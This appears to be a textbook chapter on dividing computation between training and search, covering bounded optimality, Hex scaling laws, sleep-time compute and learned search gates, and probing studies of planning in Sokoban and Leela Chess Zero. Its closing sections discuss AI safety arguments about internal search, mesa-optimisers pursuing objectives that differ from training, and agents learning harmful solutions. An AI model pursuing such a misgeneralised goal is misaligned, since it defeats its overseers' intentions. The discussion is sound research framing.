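Part of TTT-Discover's advantage over independent attempts comes from building on its earlier solutions, rather than from changing the weights. OpenEvolve, a program that reuses earlier attempts but leaves the model unchanged, reached 1.50719 and 0.9449 on the two inequalities with the same number of attempts. That is about two-fifths of the improvement from independent sampling to TTT-Discover. On the Erdős problem, OpenEvolve did worse than independent sampling. But its long prompts caused many of its answers to be cut off, so the comparison probably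 understates the benefit of reuse.

A computer can check the score on each of these problems, and the score rises gradually as solutions improve. Yuksekgonul and colleagues could therefore optimise intensively without using learned values, which mislead search in other settings. A robot that trained this intensively on one decision would have to rely on its world model and predicted rewards, and could learn to exploit their errors instead of improving the decision.

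## Dividing limited computation between training, search and the clock

A designer with a fixed computation budget can use it to train a better network or to search longer at each decision. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, raises the question of how to divide such a budget between a stronger base model and more computation at test time. If the world changes while the agent computes, a longer search also takes time in which the agent could have acted. To compare these uses, a designer needs a standard for judging an agent whose machine cannot work out the best action in every state.

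### The best program for a given machine

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compared four such standards:

- A *perfectly rational* agent takes the best action at every instant. Computing the action takes time, so no such agent exists for any task that isn't trivial.
- A *calculatively rational* agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started computing. A chess program of this kind picks the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
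- A *metalevel rational* agent picks the best sequence of computations for each decision. Picking the sequence takes time too, and is often harder than the original decision.
- A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the best program for its machine.

For a machine M, the set L_M of programs that M can run, and a set E of environments with probabilities, a bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l\in L_M} V(l,M,E),$$

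where V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l. A slow program loses utility through its late actions, so the definition needs no separate penalty for computation. It also never asks for the impossible. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them does best.

Suppose a robot has three ways to choose an action, and each second of delay reduces the action's value by a fixed amount. The last three columns give the action's value after this reduction. The numbers are invented.

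| | Time | Value of action | Delay costs 0.2 a second | Delay costs 1 a second | Delay costs 20 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.01 s | 18 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 17.8 |
| Large network | 0.1 s | 19 | 19.0 | 18.9 | 17.0 |
| Planner | 2 s | 20 | 19.6 | 18.0 | −20.0 |

Russell and Subramanian prove that when value falls by a fixed amount c per unit of time, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest q − ct, where q is the procedure's quality and t its running time. With a known deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If c is 1 per second, the large network is therefore bounded-optimal, although the planner chooses better actions. On a machine ten times as fast, the planner takes 0.2 seconds and its net value is 19.8, so it becomes the bounded-optimal choice.

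These theorems apply to tasks made of separate episodes that each end with one action, so they don't cover how one decision affects the next. The definition also excludes the computation used to produce the program, because the learning happens outside the agent. A policy can therefore be bounded-optimal on a robot's processor even if training it took more computation than it will ever save.

### Deadlines that nobody can predict

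If the agent doesn't know when it will have to act, combining procedures can work better than using any one of them. Suppose the deadline for the same robot falls at random between 0 and 4 seconds, and the robot then takes the best action it has found so far, or earns nothing if it has found none. Delay doesn't otherwise reduce its reward.

| Program | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Planner only | 10.0 |
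| Small network only | 18.0 |
| Large network only | 18.5 |
| Small network, large network, then planner | 19.4 |

The small network guarantees a reasonable action almost immediately, and the others replace that action if time allows. Russell and Subramanian prove that there is always an optimal sequence that runs its procedures in order of increasing quality and non-decreasing running time, and they give an algorithm that finds one.

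The idea was tested on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives. The sorter could use 40 networks with different running times, and accuracy was assumed to level off as running time grew. At the best letter rate, about six a minute, the optimal sequence of networks performed about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less regular.

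A designer who knows nothing about the deadline can run the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. If a program designed for the actual deadlines produces its answer at time t, the doubling sequence will have completed a program at least as good by time 4t, because the last program runs for at most 2t and the earlier ones together take less than 2t. A machine four times as fast therefore makes up for not knowing the deadlines, provided something tells the agent when to stop.

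### Ten times the training for fifteen times the search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training and search substitute for each other in Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Hex suits this study because it gets steadily harder as the board grows, and because the program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

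Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them in matches of 1,024 games. Ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo points, until strength approached perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

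The training searches used trees of 64 nodes. Jones then tested a selection of the 9×9 snapshots with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. For every tenfold increase in training compute, the agent needed about fifteen times less search compute to reach the same rating. This trade-off held down to a tree of one node, where the network plays without looking ahead. At that rate, replacing a 512-node search with a single evaluation of a network of the same size takes about 200 times the training compute.

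Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that search optimises for only one position, while training has to improve the network over the entire distribution of positions.

The exchange rate between training and search compares multiples, which can represent very different amounts of computation. Suppose training has taken 10¹⁷ operations, the limit for Jones's 9×9 runs, and search takes 10⁹ per move. Increasing training tenfold adds 9 × 10¹⁷ operations, while cutting search by a factor of fifteen saves about 9.3 × 10⁸ per move. The savings match the extra training after almost a billion moves.

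### The cheapest mixture

Jones's exchange rate also gives the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of play. If C is the training compute, the search compute needed per decision is A·C^(−β), where A depends on the required strength and β = log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18. Over N decisions the total is

$$C + N A\, C^{-\beta},$$

which is lowest when

$$C = \beta \times N A\, C^{-\beta}.$$

Training should therefore use 1.18 times as much compute as all the searches the agent will ever run, or about 54 per cent of the total. In the example above, 10¹⁷ operations of training suits an agent that will make about 85 million moves. An agent that will make a hundred times as many moves should have about eight times the training and a twelfth of the search per move. Once the search has shrunk to a single node, further training can make the agent stronger but can't reduce the search any further.

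*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a similar rule for language models, which it attributes to Villalobos and Atkinson, that doubling training compute makes up for halving inference compute. This rule corresponds to β = 1 and an equal split. Villalobos and Atkinson proposed it as a hypothesis, so its closeness to the Hex result is weak evidence for either.

The Hex rate may also not apply to other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players rotate part of the board after each move. In both games, playing strength grew as training compute to the power 0.55, so ten times the compute adds about 220 Elo points. They calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's data and do not know why it is so much higher. The cause could be the games or the networks,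 since Jones varied depth as well as width. They did not measure the value of extra search, but if it were worth as many Elo points as in Hex, ten times the training would replace only about three times the search.

A larger network needs more computation for every later evaluation, which complicates the choice further. Neumann and Gros find that the best network size for a given amount of training compute grows as that compute to the power 0.62, so ten times the compute calls for a network about four times as large. A designer who expects the agent to make many decisions should usually choose a smaller network than this and train it for longer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) cites the same argument for language models, where the model that takes the least compute to train to a given quality doesn't always take the least for training and use combined.

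A larger network sometimes plays worse. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that strength in Oware and Checkers rose with network size up to a point and then fell. In these games, many different openings lead to the same few endings, so those late positions are unusually common in the training data. The larger networks became more accurate on them and less accurate on early positions, which matter more for the result.

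In the Connect Four results, the networks' value estimates were best on the most frequent positions and worst on rare ones. A conventional solver was far faster on rare positions, which have fewer continuations left. This suggests relying on training for the common early positions and on search for the rare later ones in games like this.

### Paying for a planner's labels

As explained earlier, a policy trained on M of a planner's decisions must make more than M of its own to break even. Including the cost of fitting the network, C_fit, the break-even point is

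$$N = \frac{M\,c_{\text{plan}} + C_{\text{fit}}}{c_{\text{plan}} - c_{\text{policy}}}.$$

Take a million labels at 2 seconds each, 20 hours of fitting and a policy that runs in 0.002 seconds. The break-even point varies widely with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Decisions to break even |
|---|---|
| Each label costs one planned decision | 1.04 million |
| Each label uses four times the usual search | 4.04 million |
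| Computation during training costs a tenth as much | 104,000 |
| The planner was already in use, and its decisions were saved | 36,000 |

The option in the last row is often the most practical. A company that already runs a planner can record its decisions as labels with almost no extra computation, and then only has to fit the policy. But those labels cover only the states that the planner reached, so a policy trained on them is prone to the copying errors described earlier.

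The formula assumes that the policy decides as well as the planner, that the task stays the same, and that each label is used to train only one policy. If several networks train on the same labels, the computation used to produce those labels is divided among them. The 15.3 billion labels used to train the ChessBench network amount to roughly 530 million complete decisions by its teacher, so even a perfect copy of the teacher would have to play about 13 million games of 40 moves to save as much computation as the labelling used.

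### Language models that reason before they answer

A language model runs its network once for every *token*, a word or part of a word, it produces. A direct answer relies almost entirely on what training stored in the model's weights, so it is amortised. If the model writes out its reasoning first, it does additional computation for that one question. An answer with 2,000 tokens of reasoning requires about a hundred times as many network runs as a direct answer of 20 tokens.

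A developer can distil the reasoning into direct answers by having the model answer many questions with reasoning, then training it on the questions and final answers alone. Each label requires one full piece of reasoning, so, as in the previous calculation, the distilled model must answer at least as many questions as it trained on to save as much computation as the labels took.

Some reasoning probably can't be compressed in this way. Feng and Zhong's results on networks with a fixed number of layers suggest that a single run cannot carry out every long chain of dependent steps, whereas written reasoning lets each run build on the results of earlier ones. A common alternative is to train a smaller model on the complete reasoning. This reduces the computation needed for each step, but most of the computation must still be done for each question.

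Another way to use more computation is to draw several answers and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model of this method. In this model, drawing more answers is a better use of compute than more training when the scoring is accurate and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. For example, if each answer has a 20 per cent chance of being correct and the scoring is perfect, drawing ten answers yields a correct one 89 per cent of the time. If the chance is 1 per cent, that falls to less than 10 per cent, and better training may be the only remedy within the compute budget.

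### Preparing before the question arrives

A model often has the background to a question long before it receives the question. A coding assistant, for example, has the program's files while the programmer is still typing. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) use this idle time by prompting the model to draw inferences from the context c and rewrite it as a more useful context c′. When a question q arrives, the model answers from q and c′ with a much smaller computation budget. This method amortises the earlier computation over the questions people might ask about one context, and it stores the result as text instead of weights.

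One of their examples comes from a mathematics competition. Two players, Alice and Bob, take turns removing either 1 or 4 tokens from a stack of n. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. Before any question arrives, a model could work out that Bob can force a win exactly when n leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. The question is then how many values of n from 1 to 2,024 let Bob force a win. A model that already has the pattern only needs to add the 404 values with remainder 0 to the 405 with remainder 2, which gives 809.

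To test the method, Lin and colleagues split existing math problems into a context and a question. They also wrote more questions about the same contexts and built a coding test from real changes to software.

| Test | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| School and competition mathematics | About 5 times fewer tokens after the question for the same accuracy |
| The same, with more preparation | Accuracy up to 13% higher on school problems and 18% on competition problems |
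| School mathematics, ten questions per context | Average cost per question up to 2.5 times lower |
| Changes to several files of a program | Up to about 1.5 times fewer tokens after the task arrives |

The fivefold saving leaves out the tokens used in preparation, so it measures the time a user waits, not the total computation. The 2.5-fold saving includes preparation, but it assumes that a token produced while a user waits costs ten times as much as one produced in advance. Lin and colleagues base this ratio on the price of serving models with low delay.

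The relative price of preparation and answer tokens can determine whether preparation is worthwhile. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, preparation takes 5,000 and a prepared answer takes 200. If all tokens cost the same, preparation lowers the total cost only when there are at least seven questions about the same context. If preparation tokens cost a tenth as much, it lowers the total cost even for one question. Preparation was also less favourable in the experiment when there were few questions per context.

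More preparation did not always help. Five parallel sets of inferences generally worked better than ten, and OpenAI's o1 model gained little on the competition problems. When the computation budget after the question was large, answering from the original context worked slightly better on the school problems than using prepared notes. Lin and colleagues suspect that the notes contain distracting material. In the coding test, agents with prepared notes tended to edit more files than the task required, and agents without them again did better at high budgets.

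Lin and colleagues also found that preparation helped most when another language model rated the question as likely given its context. The benefit of any amortised policy depends on how well the designer, or in this case the model itself, predicts what will come up. The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates at which one kind of computation can replace another may differ for current models.

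### When another computation is worth its cost

All these methods fix the amount of computation for a whole class of decisions, but the benefit of thinking longer varies from state to state. The *value of computation*, a measure introduced by Russell and Wefald, is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. If the agent would now take action a₀, and would take a_c after a further computation c, then

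$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s,a_c) - Q(s,a_0)\bigr] - \text{cost}(c).$$

A computation is useful only if it might change the agent's action. Suppose a robot can charge, which is worth 20, or deliver, which is equally likely to be worth 17 or 21. Without further computation it charges. If a search reveals the true value of delivering, the robot delivers half the time and gains 1 when it does, so the search is worthwhile if running it lowers the payoff by less than 0.5. If delivering is worth either 15 or 19, the same search has no benefit, because the robot charges whatever the result.

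To work out exactly how much a search is worth, an agent would have to predict the search's result, which could take as long as searching. An agent that first calculates how long to search may therefore never act. The usual solution is to amortise this decision too, by training a small network to predict how much to search from each state.

### Acting while the search runs

In standard reinforcement learning, the environment waits until the agent has chosen an action. In *real-time reinforcement learning*, the environment advances at fixed intervals and applies a default action, usually doing nothing, if the agent has not chosen one in time. In 2019, Ramstedt and Pal formalised a version in which every decision takes exactly one time step. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose how long each decision takes.

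Their agent has three parts. A reflex policy supplies an action at every frame, Monte Carlo tree search looks for a better one, and a small network called the gate decides how long each search lasts. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the steps are:

1. The gate looks at the current state and chooses a budget of k frames, from 1 to 4.
2. The search begins. It first simulates the k − 1 actions that the reflex policy will take in the meantime, so that it plans for the state in which its own action will take effect.
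3. The reflex policy controls the game for k − 1 frames. It is the search's own policy network without lookahead, and takes about 2 milliseconds.
4. At frame k, the agent takes the action that the search found, and the gate chooses again.

The agent can run 32 simulations per frame. An agent that always uses k = 1 runs 32 simulations for every action, while one that always uses k = 4 runs 128 for every fourth action and relies on reflexes in between. Both run the same number of simulations per frame, so any difference in score comes from how they distribute the simulations. Muppidi and colleagues train the reflex and search networks first, freeze them, and then train the gate with a policy-gradient method. The gate receives only the game's reward and learns how harmful delay is from what happens while the agent is searching.

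Researchers built two board games with clocks, Speed Hex and Speed Go. The board doesn't change while the player searches, but each simulation uses one unit of a limited clock. When the clock runs out, the reflex policy plays the rest of the game.

| | Best fixed budget | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man (score) | 2149 | 2370 |
| Tetris (score) | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake (score) | 14.91 | 16.54 |
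| Speed Hex (expected score per game) | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go (expected score per game) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The gate also beat hand-written rules for the clock games, such as concentrating search in the middle of the game. These rules scored at most 0.46 in Speed Hex and 0.50 in Speed Go. Choosing k at random did much worse than any fixed budget, so varying the budget helps only if the variation fits the state.

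The gain in Tetris is much better supported than the gains in Pac-Man and Snake. In separate runs by Muppidi and colleagues to test the gate's inputs, the unmodified gate scored 2246 in Pac-Man, 44.0 in Tetris and 15.18 in Snake. Against the same fixed budgets, its advantage would be 59 per cent in Tetris but only 4 per cent in Pac-Man and 2 per cent in Snake.

The choice of frozen network can matter more than the gate. Muppidi and colleagues trained four Tetris networks with different delays. At a four-frame delay, with each network using its best number of simulations, scores ranged from 3.6 to 69.0. A designer with a weak reflex policy should probably improve it first, because it controls the game during every search and also guides the search.

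### What triggered longer searches

In Tetris, the gate chose k = 1 almost only when the board was nearly empty and any reasonable placement would do. On crowded boards it chose 2 or 4, and it never chose 3. In Snake, it mostly reacted at once but searched for longer when the snake had few safe ways to continue. Just after the snake had eaten and grown, the share of three-frame searches rose from 3.2 to 13.5 per cent.

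In Pac-Man, by contrast, the gate reacted immediately when a ghost was close and searched longest when the nearest ghost was far away. Muppidi and colleagues summarise the gate as planning deeply in dangerous or constrained states, but this description fits Tetris and Snake better than Pac-Man. The value of computation can account for both patterns. A better move is worth a lot both on a crowded Tetris board and near a ghost, but the Tetris piece takes time to fall, whereas a delay of three frames near a ghost may be fatal.

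In the clock games, the gate's choices depended on the time remaining. With a total of 300 units, it usually selected the shortest search, and with 4,100 it selected longer ones much more often. Muppidi and colleagues also tried a version of Speed Hex in which running out of time immediately loses the game. They found this a much easier test, because the gate could win mainly by conserving time while its opponents used too much.

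### From simulated delays to real ones

During training, Muppidi and colleagues paused the game while the search ran and simulated the delay by executing the reflex actions. They then tested the same gates with the game on one graphics processor and the search on another, which made the delays real. At nine frames a second, scores stayed close to those in simulation on all three types of processor. But the slowest processor could not keep up at 12 frames a second, where Tetris searches missed half of their deadlines, compared with 0.05 per cent at eight frames a second.

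The method needs a perfect simulator because the search starts by predicting where the reflex actions will lead. In these games, the rules give that prediction exactly. A robot would have to use a learned model, and if the model mispredicted the next few frames, the search would choose an action for a state that never arises. A longer search would increase this risk, because the model would have to predict further ahead, to when the planned action takes effect. Muppidi and colleagues leave using learned models and training the gate and planner together to future work.

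## Finding out whether the policy plans internally

AlphaZero's search is easy to locate because its designers wrote it as separate code. A policy that acts from a network alone has no such code, but the network may still plan, because training rewards good outputs without restricting how the layers compute them. One network might match the current state to similar ones in which some action worked well, while another might work out the results of several actions and compare them. Both could choose the same actions in every training state.

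New situations can show whether a policy plans internally or relies on stored associations. A general procedure for working out consequences still applies when familiar parts are arranged in an unfamiliar way, while stored associations may fail. The procedure could also find new ways to pursue a goal that the designer did not intend.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. This definition does not require a separate world model. Much of the evidence comes from a network that plays Sokoban and another that plays chess.

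### Giving the network more time

More search time usually improves a planner's decisions, so the simplest test is to give the network extra steps of computation and see whether its decisions improve. Guez, Mirza and colleagues ran this test on Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Their network has a grid-shaped memory that matches the board. Its three memory layers run three times before each action, and the memory carries over to the next step. They trained the network with an actor-critic method, without a model of the game or a planner.

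After a billion training steps, the network solved 99 per cent of unseen levels, compared with 96 per cent for a deep feed-forward network and 84 per cent for an agent with a built-in learned model. Guez and colleagues then forced the trained network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board doesn't change while it waits, so the network gets more computation but no new information. Its performance on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 per cent. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve.

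This gain alone is weak evidence of planning, because the memory starts empty at each level and a network might need several steps just to spread information across the board. The results on larger problems strengthen the case somewhat. The network trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven, compared with 18.5 per cent for a smaller version.

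*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tracks how the gain from eight extra steps changed as a similar network was trained. The gain appeared within 70 million training steps, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. The network may have learned to solve medium levels without the extra steps, which would be amortisation within the network. Or the gain may have shrunk because fewer medium levels remained unsolved.

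Explicit search can still solve more levels than the network alone, whatever the network does internally. On the hardest levels, a larger version of the network solved 80 per cent in under 48 minutes of evaluation, while a tree search guided by a small version solved 94 per cent but took 10 hours.

### Reading future moves from the activations

If the network forms a plan, its activations should contain the plan before the agent carries it out. Bush and colleagues looked in the activations for two facts about each square of the Sokoban board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never".

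They used *linear probes*, which are small classifiers that read a network's activations. For each possible value k, the probe computes a score

$$l_k = w_k\cdot g,$$

where g is the list of 32 activations at one square of one layer and w_k is a list of learned weights. The highest score is the probe's prediction. A whole probe has only 160 weights.

The probes' small size matters because an agent's future moves largely follow from the present board, so a powerful classifier could predict them by solving the level itself, even if the network had no plan. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse than the probes trained on activations. Letting the probes also read neighbouring squares' activations barely helped, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

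The probes also show how the plan develops. In the examples that Bush and colleagues present, several chains of planned pushes grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Some chains first follow a short, blocked route and then switch to a longer one. Over 1,000 episodes in which the agent had to stand still for five steps, the decoded plan on average matched its later behaviour better with more computation. This makes it easier to interpret the gain from waiting as planning. The evidence that the network evaluates and rejects plans is weaker because it comes from individual examples.

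The policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero runs once per move, through 15 layers with no loop. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested it on 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network doesn't. In these puzzles the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. A simple probe of the network's activations on the current board predicted the destination square of the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

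*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the test to the player's fourth move, which is the seventh move counting both sides. Accuracy was low at that distance, but still higher than with an untrained network.

### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so to show that a plan affects behaviour, researchers have to change the plan and see whether the agent acts differently.

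Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, for the agent in one set of levels and for a box in the other. The agent normally takes the short route. At each step, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route, until the agent had set off along it. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control used random weights of similar size.

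| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely between the five sets that Bush and colleagues tried, with a standard deviation of over 30 percentage points for the agent's path. Some of the effect therefore comes from any disturbance to the short route. The box results in the third layer are the clearest, because random changes there almost never worked. A merely confused agent would also be unlikely to finish the level by the other route.

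For chess, Jenner and colleagues used *activation patching*. They altered each puzzle slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that Leela's top move changed but the weaker network's output barely changed. They ran Leela on the original board but replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered board. If Leela then gives the correct move a lower probability, that square held information the network needed.

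The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares averaged only 0.55. (The comparison left out the altered square and the first move's destination, which matter for obvious reasons.)

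Jenner and colleagues also found a component that passes information from the second move's square to the first move's square. Setting this one connection to zero lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the component's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

These tests followed a single line of play, whereas search compares several. Cruz examined 609 puzzles that each had two roughly equally good first moves. Disrupting the later square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as expected if the network weighs both. But the mechanisms differed greatly between types of position, and Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

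Both chess studies therefore give evidence that Leela looks ahead in selected tactical positions, but they don't show that it runs a general search on every board. The Sokoban results are evidence of something closer to search, but in a small world where the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues report further evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a feed-forward Sokoban network. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

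### Solutions that the network overrides

Even a network that looks ahead correctly may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers, which shows the move the network would play if its computation stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranks the correct move first, but the final output is a different move. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

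The look-ahead tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Most of the correct moves in these puzzles begin a sacrifice, and the network usually replaces them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, so they changed the activations in a late layer to put less weight on limiting the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved.

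The change probably does more than restore overridden solutions, because it also let the agent solve about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Still, the result shows that finding a planning mechanism is not enough to predict an agent's choices.

The targets Leela was trained to imitate are not at fault either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that produces those targets, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move. These positions probably never arose in training, and the network seems to have carried over a preference that works well in ordinary games.

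### A model that anyone can extract from a competent policy

The experiments above each examine a particular network. Richens and colleagues take a more general approach in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025). They prove that any policy that can achieve a wide enough range of goals determines a model of its environment. The main assumptions are:

- The environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other.
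- The policy receives a goal as an input. A goal can string together many steps, such as "reach this state, then take that action", and can offer alternatives.
- For every goal up to some length, the policy's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof recovers the model by giving the policy a series of choices. Suppose action a in state s leads to state s′ with an unknown probability p. The extraction works roughly as follows:

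1. Give the policy a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. Both require it to return to s and take action a 100 times. One succeeds if it lands in s′ at most k times, and the other if it lands there more than k times. The policy commits to one with its first action.
2. Repeat this for different values of k, and record the smallest k for which the policy chooses "at most k".
3. Divide that k by 100 to estimate p.

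If p is 0.3, a perfect policy switches at k = 30, where "at most k" becomes the more likely outcome. A policy with δ = 0.2 may choose the less likely option when the two chances are close, but it still has to switch at 29, 30 or 31. More repetitions make the estimate more precise, so a policy that can achieve longer goals yields a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for policies competent only at one-step goals.

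Being able to recover a model from a policy doesn't imply that the policy plans with it. An enormous table that lists the best action for every state and every goal would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and anyone could recover the transition probabilities from its entries, but choosing an action would take only one lookup. Such a table would be far too large to build, so a compact policy with the same competence probably computes something, but the theorem doesn't establish whether that computation is planning.

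It also doesn't apply directly to the two networks above. Each was trained for a single goal rather than a wide range of goals, and a pushed box or captured piece can't always be returned to where it was.

### Learning to search by acting

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on reward alone can produce a search algorithm. The agent starts at the root of a hidden tree, and one of the leaves is the goal. At each step it sees only the current node and whether that node is a dead end, the goal or neither. It can move down to a child or back up to the parent. It earns a reward only at the goal, and the episode ends if it repeats an action at the same node.

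The natural solution is *depth-first search*, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up to the nearest untried alternative. Yang and colleagues show that a simplified transformer can do this with two attention heads. One retrieves the actions already tried at the current node, and the other detects dead ends, which trigger a move back up the tree.

They then prove that a policy-gradient method finds this solution without demonstrations if it trains first on trees one level deep and then on trees two levels deep. The resulting policy also succeeds on deeper trees, although it never trained on any.

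If some branches are more likely to contain the goal, an agent trained with discounting learns to try those first. Suppose the root has two leaves, which contain the goal with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Starting with the more likely leaf takes one move if it contains the goal and three if it doesn't, an average of 1.4. The opposite order averages 2.6. Without discounting, both orders earn the same reward because both always reach the goal.

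The proof covers a highly simplified network trained in stages. The agent searches by moving through the tree, using its record of past steps as memory. The proof therefore shows that a transformer can learn to search over many steps, but not that it can search within one pass through its layers.

### Whether amortised agents are safer

Some AI safety researchers argue that an advanced agent's dangers depend on whether it is amortised. A planner with enough computation can choose a course of action unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on its objective. They argue that an amortised agent's behaviour stays close to its training data, and that the agent does not aim at reward when it acts, although reward shapes it during training. They also argue that a network with a fixed number of layers lacks the loops and branches that a powerful internal search would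 seem to need.

If they are right, designers can make such an agent safer by choosing its training data well, and the main remaining danger is that it generalises wrongly. However, the argument's proponents expect advanced systems to combine both kinds of optimisation, and they are unsure how likely internal search is.

Critics of the first claim reply that the training data may contain the dangerous behaviour. A reinforcement learning agent generates much of its own data, and more computation lets it explore more. It may then discover and learn the same harmful solutions that a planner would find. Checking all that experience could be as hard as checking a planner's search.

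The experiments give the first claim partial support. Leela's preference for safe moves pulls it towards typical play, even when its look-ahead has found something better. But a small change to its activations brought out solutions that its normal output had hidden, so tests of ordinary behaviour can underestimate what a network can do. The Sokoban network's success with seven boxes shows that a policy's skills can extend well beyond its training levels. And familiar behaviour isn't always safe, as when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin to the end of the level.

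The evidence fits the second claim better. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output is higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move Leela chooses, so the policy is not simply picking the move that the network values most. None of these studies identifies an internal representation of reward that the network maximises, but they were not designed to look for one, so this is only weak evidence that none exists.

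The third claim looks too strong if it means that a feed-forward network can't look ahead at all. Leela looks ahead within 15 layers and seems to compare alternatives in some positions. Fixed depth still appears to be a limit, since Cruz found that Leela could look ahead to about the seventh move at most. In the ChessBench trials, deeper networks of the same size solved more puzzles up to a point, which is consistent with such a limit but could have other causes.

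However, the limit applies only to a single pass. A language model that writes out its reasoning avoids it by using many passes for one decision. An agent that runs its networks inside an explicit search, as AlphaZero does, optimises each decision as it arises, even if all its networks are amortised.

### Mesa-optimisation, selection and control

Concern about internal search predates these experiments. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. They call a trained model a *mesa-optimiser* if it is itself an optimiser. Its objective may differ from the one used in training, in which case it could plan flexibly in pursuit of the wrong goal.

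On present evidence, neither network fully meets this definition. The Sokoban network appears to search, and Leela appears to compare at least some lines of play, but nobody has found in either network the explicit objective the definition requires. A network can pursue the wrong goal without any search, so ruling out mesa-optimisation would not rule out goal misgeneralisation.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) draws a different distinction, between selection and control. A *selection* process can try many candidates, evaluate each one, and discard the bad ones. A *control* process, such as a thermostat, acts on one unfolding situation and can't undo its actions. Training is selection because it tests many parameter settings, while the trained policy is a controller because its actions have real effects. A controller can also contain selection, as when a chess program searches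 before it moves.

This distinction helps explain why the two kinds of learned search look so different. The agent in Yang and colleagues' tree can always back up, so it can try branches by visiting them. In Sokoban a bad push may be permanent, so an agent has to reject bad routes before it pushes anything. Bush and colleagues decoded revised routes from inside a network trained only as a controller, and these revisions look like selection of this kind.
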